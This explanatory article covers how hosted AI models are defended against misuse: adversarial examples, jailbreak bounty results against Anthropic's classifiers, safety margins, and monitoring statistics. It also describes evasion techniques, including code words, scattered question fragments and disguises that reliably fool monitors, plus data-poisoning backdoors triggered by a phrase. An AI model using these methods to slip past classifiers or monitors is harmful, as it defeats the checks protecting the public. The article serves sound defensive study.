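# Structural Advantages That Defenders of Deployed AI Models Hold over Attackers

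## Why attackers usually win, and what changes when a model is run as a service

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people deliberately make machine-learning systems misbehave, and how their builders can stop them. Attackers have usually won so far, but most of the evidence comes from experiments in which the attacker has a model that does not change and can try as often as they like, anonymously and at no risk. By contrast, a company that sells access to a model on its own servers trains the model, sees every request, chooses its customers, and can change the system overnight or take an abuser to court. How far these powers offset the attacker's usual advantages is an open question.

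### Four terms

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model make a mistake. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*) changed the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person can't see the change, but an image classifier labelled the altered picture a gibbon with high confidence.

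The reason such small changes work is easiest to see in a model that merely computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the attacker shifts each of n input numbers by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The sum then moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. An image holds many thousands of numbers, so shifts too small to see add up to a large one. For a real neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues put the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient tells the attacker, for each input number, which way to move it to increase the model's error. The change to the image is

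η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the error, θ the model's parameters, x the image and y its correct label. One such step, with ε at 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, drove a simple classifier of handwritten digits to an error rate of 99.9%. The attacker needs θ to compute the step directly, so it matters a good deal who holds the parameters.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for dangerous know-how and says it is for a spy thriller. The paper treats jailbreaks as the same problem as adversarial examples, but in language instead of images.

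Users can reach a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its operator's servers, so the operator keeps the trained parameters, or weights, and sees the requests. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. An attacker targeting a hosted model has what NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls query access, which means they can send inputs and read the answers.

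### The contest that researchers usually study

Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe the usual one for adversarial examples. The classifier f stays fixed. The attacker wants a wrong label, either any wrong label or a particular one, and may turn an input x into any x' that lies within a distance ε of it. A common measure of robustness is then

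average over (x, y) of [ maximum of L(f(x'), y) over all x' with D(x, x') < ε ],

where D measures distance and L measures how wrong the answer is. For each input, the formula takes the most damaging change that exists, however hard it would be to find.

Carlini and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. In the strict version, called white-box, the attacker also has the model's parameters, whereas in a black-box attack they can only query the model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that the white-box setting became the most common because it allows the strongest attacks, and therefore the most accurate measure of a defence, and because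 researchers made it practical by publishing their models.

The effort an attack takes hardly matters. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. The attacker is anonymous, can make as many private attempts as they want, and faces no penalty when an attempt fails.

Such a lopsided game is worth studying because a defence that survives a white-box attacker will also survive a black-box one, but not necessarily the reverse. Still, the game can be a poor match for real abuse. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that most defence papers studied abstract games with no link to a specific security concern. For instance, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or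 film a television screen to get past the copyright filter. They don't need their changes to be invisible, and neither does someone writing a jailbreak, who can type any text they like.

### Six advantages of the attacker

Some features of this contest favour the attacker whatever the skill of the two sides.

1. The attacker moves second. The defender has to settle on a defence and deploy it, and the attacker then designs an attack with that defence in view.
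2. The attacker needs one success, while the defender must cover every input. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, puts this in logical terms: a claim to have an attack need only be existential, and a claim to have a defence is implicitly universal.
3. The attacker can practise unseen. With the weights in hand they do the work on their own computer, where the defender, as Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, point out, has no view of it. Without the weights they can train a substitute that imitates the target's answers and practise on that, a method that OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes.
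4. The attacker loses nothing by failing. Even research on black-box attacks, according to Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, used to count all queries alike, including those that a real system would flag, or mark as suspicious.
5. The attacker can work on one input at a time. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, cite a defence called MagNet, which relied on a model of what all genuine inputs look like. Two researchers broke it by searching for individual points where that model was wrong.
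6. The attacker has no duty to keep the system useful for others. The defender does, and pays for robustness in accuracy. When Marro and Lombardi trained small classifiers to resist attack, accuracy on ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, went from 48–56% to 45–51%. NIST calls the trade-off inherent.

Marro and Lombardi also formalized the gap between finding one successful attack and preventing all of them. An attacker asks whether there exists a nearby input x' that changes the classifier's answer. Someone training a robust classifier asks whether there exist parameters θ such that the answer stays the same for all nearby x'. For networks built from common ReLU units, Marro and Lombardi proved that the attacker's question is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. The trainer's question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for a single input x, and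 complexity theorists believe that such problems are strictly harder than NP-complete ones.

The proof concerns the hardest cases, which may look nothing like the networks people train. It also covers only defences that the defender builds in during training. Marro and Lombardi considered a defender who instead tests each input as it arrives, by running an attack on it and flagging it if the attack succeeds. Running this test is NP-hard, and defeating it with larger changes than it covers is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, so the attacker now has the harder problem. However, the defender has to do a lot of computation for every input.

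Recent results support the more pessimistic half of the theory. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (text that a third party plants to turn a model against its own user). They broke most of the defences with a success rate above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Their automated attacks repeatedly revised a prompt based on the system's responses, while more than 500 people competed to find attacks by hand. In a subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human competitors collectively succeeded every time.

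The team assumed an attacker with ample computing power because it wanted to know whether each defence works at all, not how much computing it takes to break.

The attackers' record may partly reflect what researchers choose to publish. Zhang classified the works cited in 16 overviews of AI security and found 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences. Companies also have reasons not to publish defences that work. This bias can hardly explain the results of Nasr and colleagues, though, because they followed each defence paper's own test procedure and added further benchmarks.

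### What the operator of a service can do

Chen and colleagues argued in 2019 that the defender of a remotely hosted classifier has "a much larger space of actions" than research had explored. They mainly meant the ability to remember past queries. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, brings together five such options, each of which removes a condition that the classic setting assumes.

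| Lever | Assumption of the classic setting that it removes | Attacker advantage it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Control over training | A single given classifier must answer every input | Needing only one success |
| Sight of the traffic | Attempts are private, and the defender judges each input alone | Practising unseen; working on one input at a time |
| Control over access | The attacker has no identity, and all users get the same system | Losing nothing by failing; having no duty to keep the system useful |
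| Power to change the system | The model stays as it was when the attacker began to study it | Moving second |
| Recourse to the law | A failed attempt carries no penalty | Losing nothing by failing |

The operator can choose what the model learns. Redwood Research suggests leaving virology and synthetic biology out of the general model's training data and offering them through a separate service with stricter checks. The operator can also train the model to refuse certain requests and add safety classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that check requests or answers and block harmful ones. An attacker then has to get past both the refusal training and the classifiers with the same request, and even then the model may be unable to answer because the subject was left out of its training data.

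Gilmer and colleagues observe that the defender gains a significant advantage if the attacker has to go first. An attack method fixed in advance produces a particular distribution of inputs, and the defender can train a new model on samples from it. Defence papers usually let the defender move only once, but the operator of a service can move again after every attack it notices.

Traffic, access and the law together put a price on failure. Debenedetti and colleagues write the attacker's bill as

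cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where the Qs count queries, c₀ is the small cost of sending any query at all, and c_flagged is the much larger cost of one that the system flags, such as a suspended account. They then measured six configurations of existing attacks on an image classifier, treating the label that the attacker wanted to escape as the one that triggers a flag. In every configuration at least half of the queries would have raised a flag. The most economical attack needed a median of 328 queries, of which 244 fell in that class. On a service that closed an account at each flag, that would mean some 244 accounts for one altered picture.

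Attackers can adapt to flagging as well. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned the attacks to avoid flags and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though some of the new attacks needed vastly more harmless-looking queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) counters that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

A ban does little to stop someone who can open a new account in a minute. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that accounts are somewhat hard to obtain, for example because each requires a valid credit card or phone number, and judge their defence by how many accounts an attacker must use up. Redwood Research would go further for the most dangerous subjects. Users would submit a passport, and the operator would refer anyone it caught seeking help with bioterrorism to the FBI and consider suing them for breach of contract.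 Identity checks also make it easier to keep the model useful, because an operator can restrict a sensitive subject to users it has checked instead of blocking it for everyone.

These measures all depend on requests passing through the operator's servers, and Redwood Research says its proposals do not help with open models.

### Never failing, and keeping harm rare

A defender may want a system that never fails on any input. Carlini and colleagues call this a negative goal, because the defender would have to show that no attack exists. Ordinary testing provides only weak evidence of that. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the flaw, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately. Most of the levers don't help with this goal. When an operator bans a user who has found a jailbreak, the jailbreak still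 exists, and a worst-case measure still counts it.

A defender may instead want serious harm to be rare. Success then depends on how many people try, how likely each of them is to get enough forbidden help before the operator stops them, and how much damage they can do with it. This standard is still stricter than a low error rate among ordinary users, because attackers deliberately look for the errors. But it allows some failures, while a worst-case standard allows none, so anything that makes an attack slower, more expensive or riskier helps. Redwood Research applies this reasoning to cybercrime, suggesting that keeping criminals from making more than 100,000 requests might be enough to keep the damage below 100 million dollars.

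The five levers are meant to keep harm rare, and testing them calls for different experiments. Carlini and colleagues similarly say that evaluating a spam filter whose workings the spammer cannot see should look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) builds such an experiment for language models. The defender may track a user's requests across separate conversations, and the attacker may use weaker models for part of the work. The researchers measure how much the strong model adds to the misuse and how easily the defender can detect that misuse.

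The defender's advantage depends heavily on how many requests an attacker needs to cause a given harm. Redwood Research assumes that a would-be bioterrorist needs at least hundreds of answers. It acknowledges that its argument may depend entirely on this assumption, since on another view of the threat, one to thirty very good answers would be dangerous.

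## Control over training: building refusals and classifiers before the attacker arrives

A developer can spend months training a model to refuse harmful requests and building safety classifiers before any outsider sends it a request. It can also leave dangerous subjects out of the training data, which matters most for models whose weights become public.

### Refusal training

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict text, most of it from the public web. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Some pair a harmful question with a refusal, and others pair an ordinary question with a helpful answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can also use that reasoning to follow the developer's rules, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

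Refusal training alone does badly against practised attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its own training, and 86% worked. They used only jailbreaks that had worked on a model without safety training, so the refusal training stopped about one in seven.

They also replayed a sample of prompts that people had written to get past a better-protected system. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of these, and the refusal-trained model to about 14%. Adding a classifier that checked requests cut this to 2%, and adding another that checked answers cut it to 0.5%. The 16% starting figure is low, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that even an unprotected model often gave nothing harmful.

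### From written rules to a working filter

Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, set out to stop universal jailbreaks rather than every harmful answer. Like Redwood Research, they assume that a non-expert trying to build a chemical or biological weapon would need help with many separate steps. That help would have to be detailed and reliable, because a non-expert can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. On this view, a jailbreak that works only in isolated cases matters much less than one that works on nearly every question.

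The developer first writes a constitution, a list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. Allowed topics include common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Listing the allowed topics keeps the classifiers from blocking too much. Because the rules are written in plain language, the developer can respond to a new threat by editing them and generating new training data.

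A language model then turns the rules into examples. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, one trained to be useful but not to refuse, to write requests in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Another prompted model removes any refusals. Software creates more examples by translating, paraphrasing or rewriting the existing ones in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining these methods. Given descriptions of jailbreak techniques, the helpful-only model also generates new attacks, including some that unfold over a long conversation. Contractors supply a pool of harmless requests. The developer can therefore train against many attacks before any attacker arrives, but only those that it or its models can come up with.

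Anthropic used these examples to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's request and learns to block forbidden questions. It also learns to block requests that set up a code for the answer, so that only someone who had seen the request could understand it.

The output classifier reads the answer while the model is still writing it, since users of a chatbot see the text as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there. During training, the estimate after token k is

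p_k = (1 − ω) · σ(z_k) + ω · max(σ(z_1), …, σ(z_k)),

where z_k is the classifier's raw score at that point and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The weight ω starts at 0, so that every token's own score counts, which makes learning stable. It reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training, and from then on only the highest score so far counts. This matches how the classifier works in use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

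Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for the two classifiers last, trying many combinations and taking the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use, the classifiers could raise the rate of wrongful refusals by at most half a percentage point. The limit was 5% each for single questions and for a set of harmless requests that look dangerous.

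### What attackers did to the first version

Anthropic first tested a prototype built for robustness above almost everything else. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic used HackerOne, a security bounty platform, to invite 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got ten forbidden questions answered. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

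An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. Many of the better reports exploited the grading more than the classifiers. Participants reworded a question until it was close to harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to cover items on the grader's checklist. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

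Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the best participant got answers to only six questions across all their reports. If a dangerous process has N independent steps, and an attacker has a 0.6 probability of getting a detailed answer to each, the chance of getting all of them is 0.6 to the power N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. Sharma and colleagues estimated the benefit with a simple model of this kind, which they stress is only an illustration. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and an attacker who fails at one can try again.

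The earlier version refused 44% of traffic, too much for a product, so Anthropic built an improved one with smaller classifiers, more training data and a longer list of permitted subjects. It cut the success rate of the automated jailbreaks, which now targeted only chemical weapons, from 86% to 4.4%, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. With rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

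*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the work, describes a public test that followed in February 2025, when Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent a combined total of roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, and it gave participants an automatic grader that immediately told them whether an answer was good enough, so the demo was closer to the classic contest against a fixed target than to an attack on a live service.

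### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced many of the remaining failures to the separation between the two classifiers. Some attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden question through harmless text and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model use code words in its answer, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients, so the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the request.

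Disguises of this kind also make the model's answers less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from its normal 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It increased the compute needed for the safeguards by 50%, so the team put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it to screen everything and pass on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the traffic. This first classifier can be oversensitive because the exchanges it flags are checked again, not refused.

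In the final design, a linear probe does the screening. A probe is a weighted sum of the numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while it writes:

p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b),

where ψ_t holds the model's internal activations at token t, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. For a mid-sized open model, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

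The probe was hard to train because the labels apply to whole conversations. Two conversations may share a harmless opening before one turns dangerous, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave most weight in training to the places where the probe's harm score was highest. The probe can then rate the shared opening as harmless without penalty. The finished probe flags about 5.5% of traffic as suspicious. A larger classifier then scores those exchanges too, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

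The table shows how each design performed against paid attackers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gives. A universal jailbreak did this for all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks among them | Compute cost (first generation = 100) | Real traffic refused |
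|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost of the classifiers has clearly fallen. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model. The gain in robustness is harder to establish. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. At the first generation's rate, their 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 such vulnerabilities, but even with no improvement, chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The guarded models and the terms of the bounty also changed between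 tests. Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The reported drop in refusals calls for similar caution because its size depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt first-generation system, it fell by about a third.

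### The safety margin

Every classifier trades missed attacks against false positives, and Anthropic has recently chosen to accept more false positives. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on its outputs). Many security requests are dual-use, and Anthropic sorts them by risk. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk ones, such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). They also block a large share of low-risk requests, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find, and some plainly benign ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls this extra range of blocked requests the safety margin.

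An invented example shows how the margin helps. Suppose a classifier scores every request. Harmless requests score 0 on average and attacks score 4, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The operator blocks everything above a threshold. Then someone discovers a trick that lowers any request's score by 1.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked, per million | Attacks missed, per 100 | Attacks missed with the trick, per 100 |
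|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 | 16 | 50 |
| 2 | 22,750 | 2.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 158,700 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 cuts the share of attacks missed from about one in six to one in 740, but the operator now turns away one harmless request in six. The trick also helps attackers much less, getting about one in 44 attacks past a threshold of 1, compared with half past a threshold of 3. At the lower threshold, most of the requests it lets through originally scored between 1 and 2, and nearly all of those were harmless.

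The margin also matters against an attacker who keeps trying. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts without a trick has a 90% chance of at least one success at a threshold of 2, and a 13% chance at a threshold of 1. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one instance, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for over two weeks. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the comparison with weaker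 models is a sensible test because a jailbreak adds little to an attacker's abilities if it yields only what other models provide without one.

A margin offers no such protection against a universal jailbreak, which also gives access to the harmful core. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing found no universal jailbreak before the launch. However, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, made progress towards one in a brief initial trial.

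The wide margin inconveniences users because the classifiers also flag harmless requests. When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers flagged something in just under 5% of sessions, and they caught most requests about biology and chemistry. The service passed these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. OpenAI made a similar choice the following month. Its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. A wide margin inconveniences users less when they can still get a decent answer from a model with less dangerous abilities. Better classifiers can also help. Anthropic again chose a wide margin for the later Fable 5.1, but with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

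### How long experts need

Companies' own bounties are hard to compare with one another, but AISI attacks models from several developers and records how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The specialists jailbroke the earlier model in 10 minutes with a technique that was already public. The later model took them more than seven hours and required a new technique, about a 40-fold increase in effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

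Protection varies by type of harm and by company, though. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, reports that on one model a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other kinds of harm took about 10 minutes. It also reports that among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. This figure doesn't belong in the earlier comparison because it concerns hacking rather than biology. Davies also calls time a rough measure.

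AISI attributes the gains to the effort companies put into their defences, not to the models' growing intelligence. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in its robustness (R² = 0.097), although some researchers had expected that a clever enough model would recognize when someone was trying to misuse it. The two timings on a single model are stronger evidence, because its intelligence was the same in both cases and it held out some 30 times longer on the subject its developer had worked to protect. Companies can also use computing power to strengthen their defences. By the time it published the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, and it planned to keep running automated attacks after the release.

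As of December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and Davies said in his talk that his team's attacks grew more sophisticated each time the defences improved. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A few months later, in a brief trial of Fable 5, AISI made only partial progress towards a universal jailbreak. Training before release has therefore made attacks take more time and resources, at least in the subjects that developers care about most, but attackers still act after the defences are in place and need only one success.

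Some of these attacks are conspicuous. While a New York Times reporter watched, the team's software sent thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot before the chatbot produced the instructions they wanted. An operator looking for that kind of traffic would have a good chance of noticing it.

### Poisoned training data

Developers take much of their models' training text from the public web, where an attacker can plant documents that create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

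Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

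The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, and the models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the effect. So as training sets grow, an attacker has more places to plant documents and needs hardly any more of them.

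Souly and colleagues also tested an attack closer to a jailbreak than making a model output gibberish. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on examples in which it refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Here too, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. But an outsider would find it harder to plant examples in a company's fine-tuning data than on the open web. The attacker might have to infiltrate a contractor, and researchers have studied the feasibility of infiltration much less than that of poisoning web data.

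The team did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product or test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later safety training. Earlier research on that question is inconclusive. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The figure of 250 documents also applies only to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor that made an AI agent take harmful actions in a specific situation might need more.

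Poisoning also reverses the usual order, because the attacker has to act first by planting the documents before training. The developer can then filter the data, search the finished model for backdoors and train it further. If a trigger still activated a backdoor, a separate classifier would check the model's output. However, the classifier is itself a fine-tuned language model, so its training data could also have included poisoned web text.

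## Catching an attacker over many requests

In the classic setting, an attacker can try repeatedly without penalty, but on a hosted model each attempt leaves evidence, so the operator can look for the attacker as well as the harmful answer. If attackers have to send many harmful requests, a monitor that misses most of those requests may still catch most of the attackers.

### The chance of at least one detection

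Suppose a monitor catches each harmful request with probability p, and catching or missing one has no bearing on the next. It misses a single request with probability 1 − p and misses n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it catches at least one is

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Harmful requests sent | Chance of being caught if p = 1% | Chance of being caught if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
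| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.99% |

The figure of 99.4% comes from the Redwood Research essay on managing misuse, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote with contributions from Buck Shlegeris. In its example, the operator of a service for biology questions can afford to have experts read the most suspicious 0.1% of requests. Catastrophic misuse takes 100 requests, and each has a 5% chance of landing in that 0.1%, so the experts catch nearly every attacker before they finish. If the experts read a random 0.1% instead, they would catch fewer than one attacker in ten.

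An attacker who wants a single forbidden answer usually has the advantage of needing to succeed only once. When the attacker needs a hundred answers, that advantage shifts to the operator, who needs to notice only one of the hundred requests to catch the attacker.

The chance of detection then depends on n, the number of queries. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse are adequate, assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. At p = 5%, 24 queries give a 71% chance of detection and 60 give 95%. Anthropic concedes that a non-expert might instead get a useful plan in one short session and carry it out without the model. It considers this less likely but says it can't be confident, and it acknowledges that its protection is weaker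 in that case. If an attacker needs only one request, the monitor has a 5% chance of catching it, and the operator has to rely on blocking the answer.

Cybercrime is easier to catch this way, because criminals who use a model to save labour need it constantly. If a gang needs to make 10,000 requests, a monitor with a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching each one will expose the gang 99% of the time.

### When one technique fools the monitor every time

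The formula assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught, but an attacker who has found a disguise that works will use it again. Suppose two monitors each catch 5% of all harmful requests, so a test that measures only the average catch rate scores them the same. The first has a 5% chance of catching any harmful request, whoever sends it. The second catches everything that 5% of attackers send and nothing from the other 95%, who know a disguise it can't detect. Over 100 requests per attacker, the first monitor catches 99.4% of attackers and the second catches 5%.

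Real monitors probably lie somewhere in between. If a share q of attackers have a technique that always works, the chance of catching an attacker becomes

P(caught) = (1 − q) · [1 − (1 − p)^n].

With q at 10%, p at 5% and n at 100, the probability of detection is 89%, and more requests cannot raise it above 90%. Any variation in how visible attackers are makes detection less likely than it would be if every attacker had the average p, because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p.

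Greenblatt and Shlegeris say that their scheme would fail in this way if a user could jailbreak the model and also get past the monitors every time. They propose running several different monitors. These could use base models of different strengths and different training data, and one might read only the request while another reads only the answer. The operator could also delete or paraphrase random parts of the text before a monitor reads it, and choose at random which monitors to run, so that an attacker can't count on facing the same check twice.

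A monitor that sees less of the text is harder to fool but also worse at its ordinary job, which is how code words got past Anthropic's first classifiers. A set of monitors with partial views therefore needs at least one that sees the whole exchange. Monitors trained on similar data may also miss the same attacks, however many of them there are.

### False flags and rare attackers

Most people who use a model are not attacking it, so most flags are false even when the monitor is accurate. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and its monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1%, which produces about 10,000 false flags. If 1,000 of the day's requests are harmful and the monitor catches 5% of them, it correctly flags 50. Reviewers would read about 200 harmless requests for each harmful one. At ten minutes per request, reviewing one day's flags would take nearly 1,700 hours.

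The operator can do much better by counting flags per account. Take an attacker and an ordinary user who each send 100 requests to that same monitor:

| Flags needed before a person looks | Attackers reviewed | Ordinary users reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 0.46% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 0.015% |

Waiting for a third flag lets about one attacker in nine escape review, but it cuts the number of ordinary users under review by a factor of more than 600. However, a user's false flags are no more independent of each other than real ones are. A virologist may set off the monitor every day for legitimate reasons, and would then collect more flags than a careful attacker. Someone who understands the subject has to read those cases, and it helps to know who the user is and why they signed up.

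The operator can also set one threshold for automatic action and a stricter one for human attention. At Claude Fable 5's launch, nearly 5% of sessions were flagged. A company can tolerate that rate when software merely passes the flagged requests to a weaker model, but it could hardly have people read that many sessions. Redwood Research similarly suggests rejecting perhaps the most suspicious 2% of requests and having people read the top 0.2%. The drawback of rejecting requests is that an attacker learns something from each rejection and can adjust, which a silent flag avoids.

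With fewer false positives, each remaining flag is more likely to be real. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its new cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests. The same cut in the example above would leave 80 false flags for each real one instead of 200. However, part of Anthropic's improvement came from a policy change that let users of Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, which its classifiers had previously blocked.

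### From a flag to a ban

A classifier that blocks answers has to run while the user waits. Offline monitoring runs later on stored conversations, so Anthropic can use slower and more powerful classifiers for it. The company uses them to find jailbreaks that people are using and to estimate how often new ones appear. It also planned to run them on traffic from its bug bounty, where participants are known to be attempting jailbreaks. This would directly measure how many successful attackers the monitoring detects.

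People then review some of what the classifiers find. By default, Anthropic employees cannot read the conversations the company retains from business customers on its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), a small group of approved reviewers can open them when, for example, an automated system has flagged the content. Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

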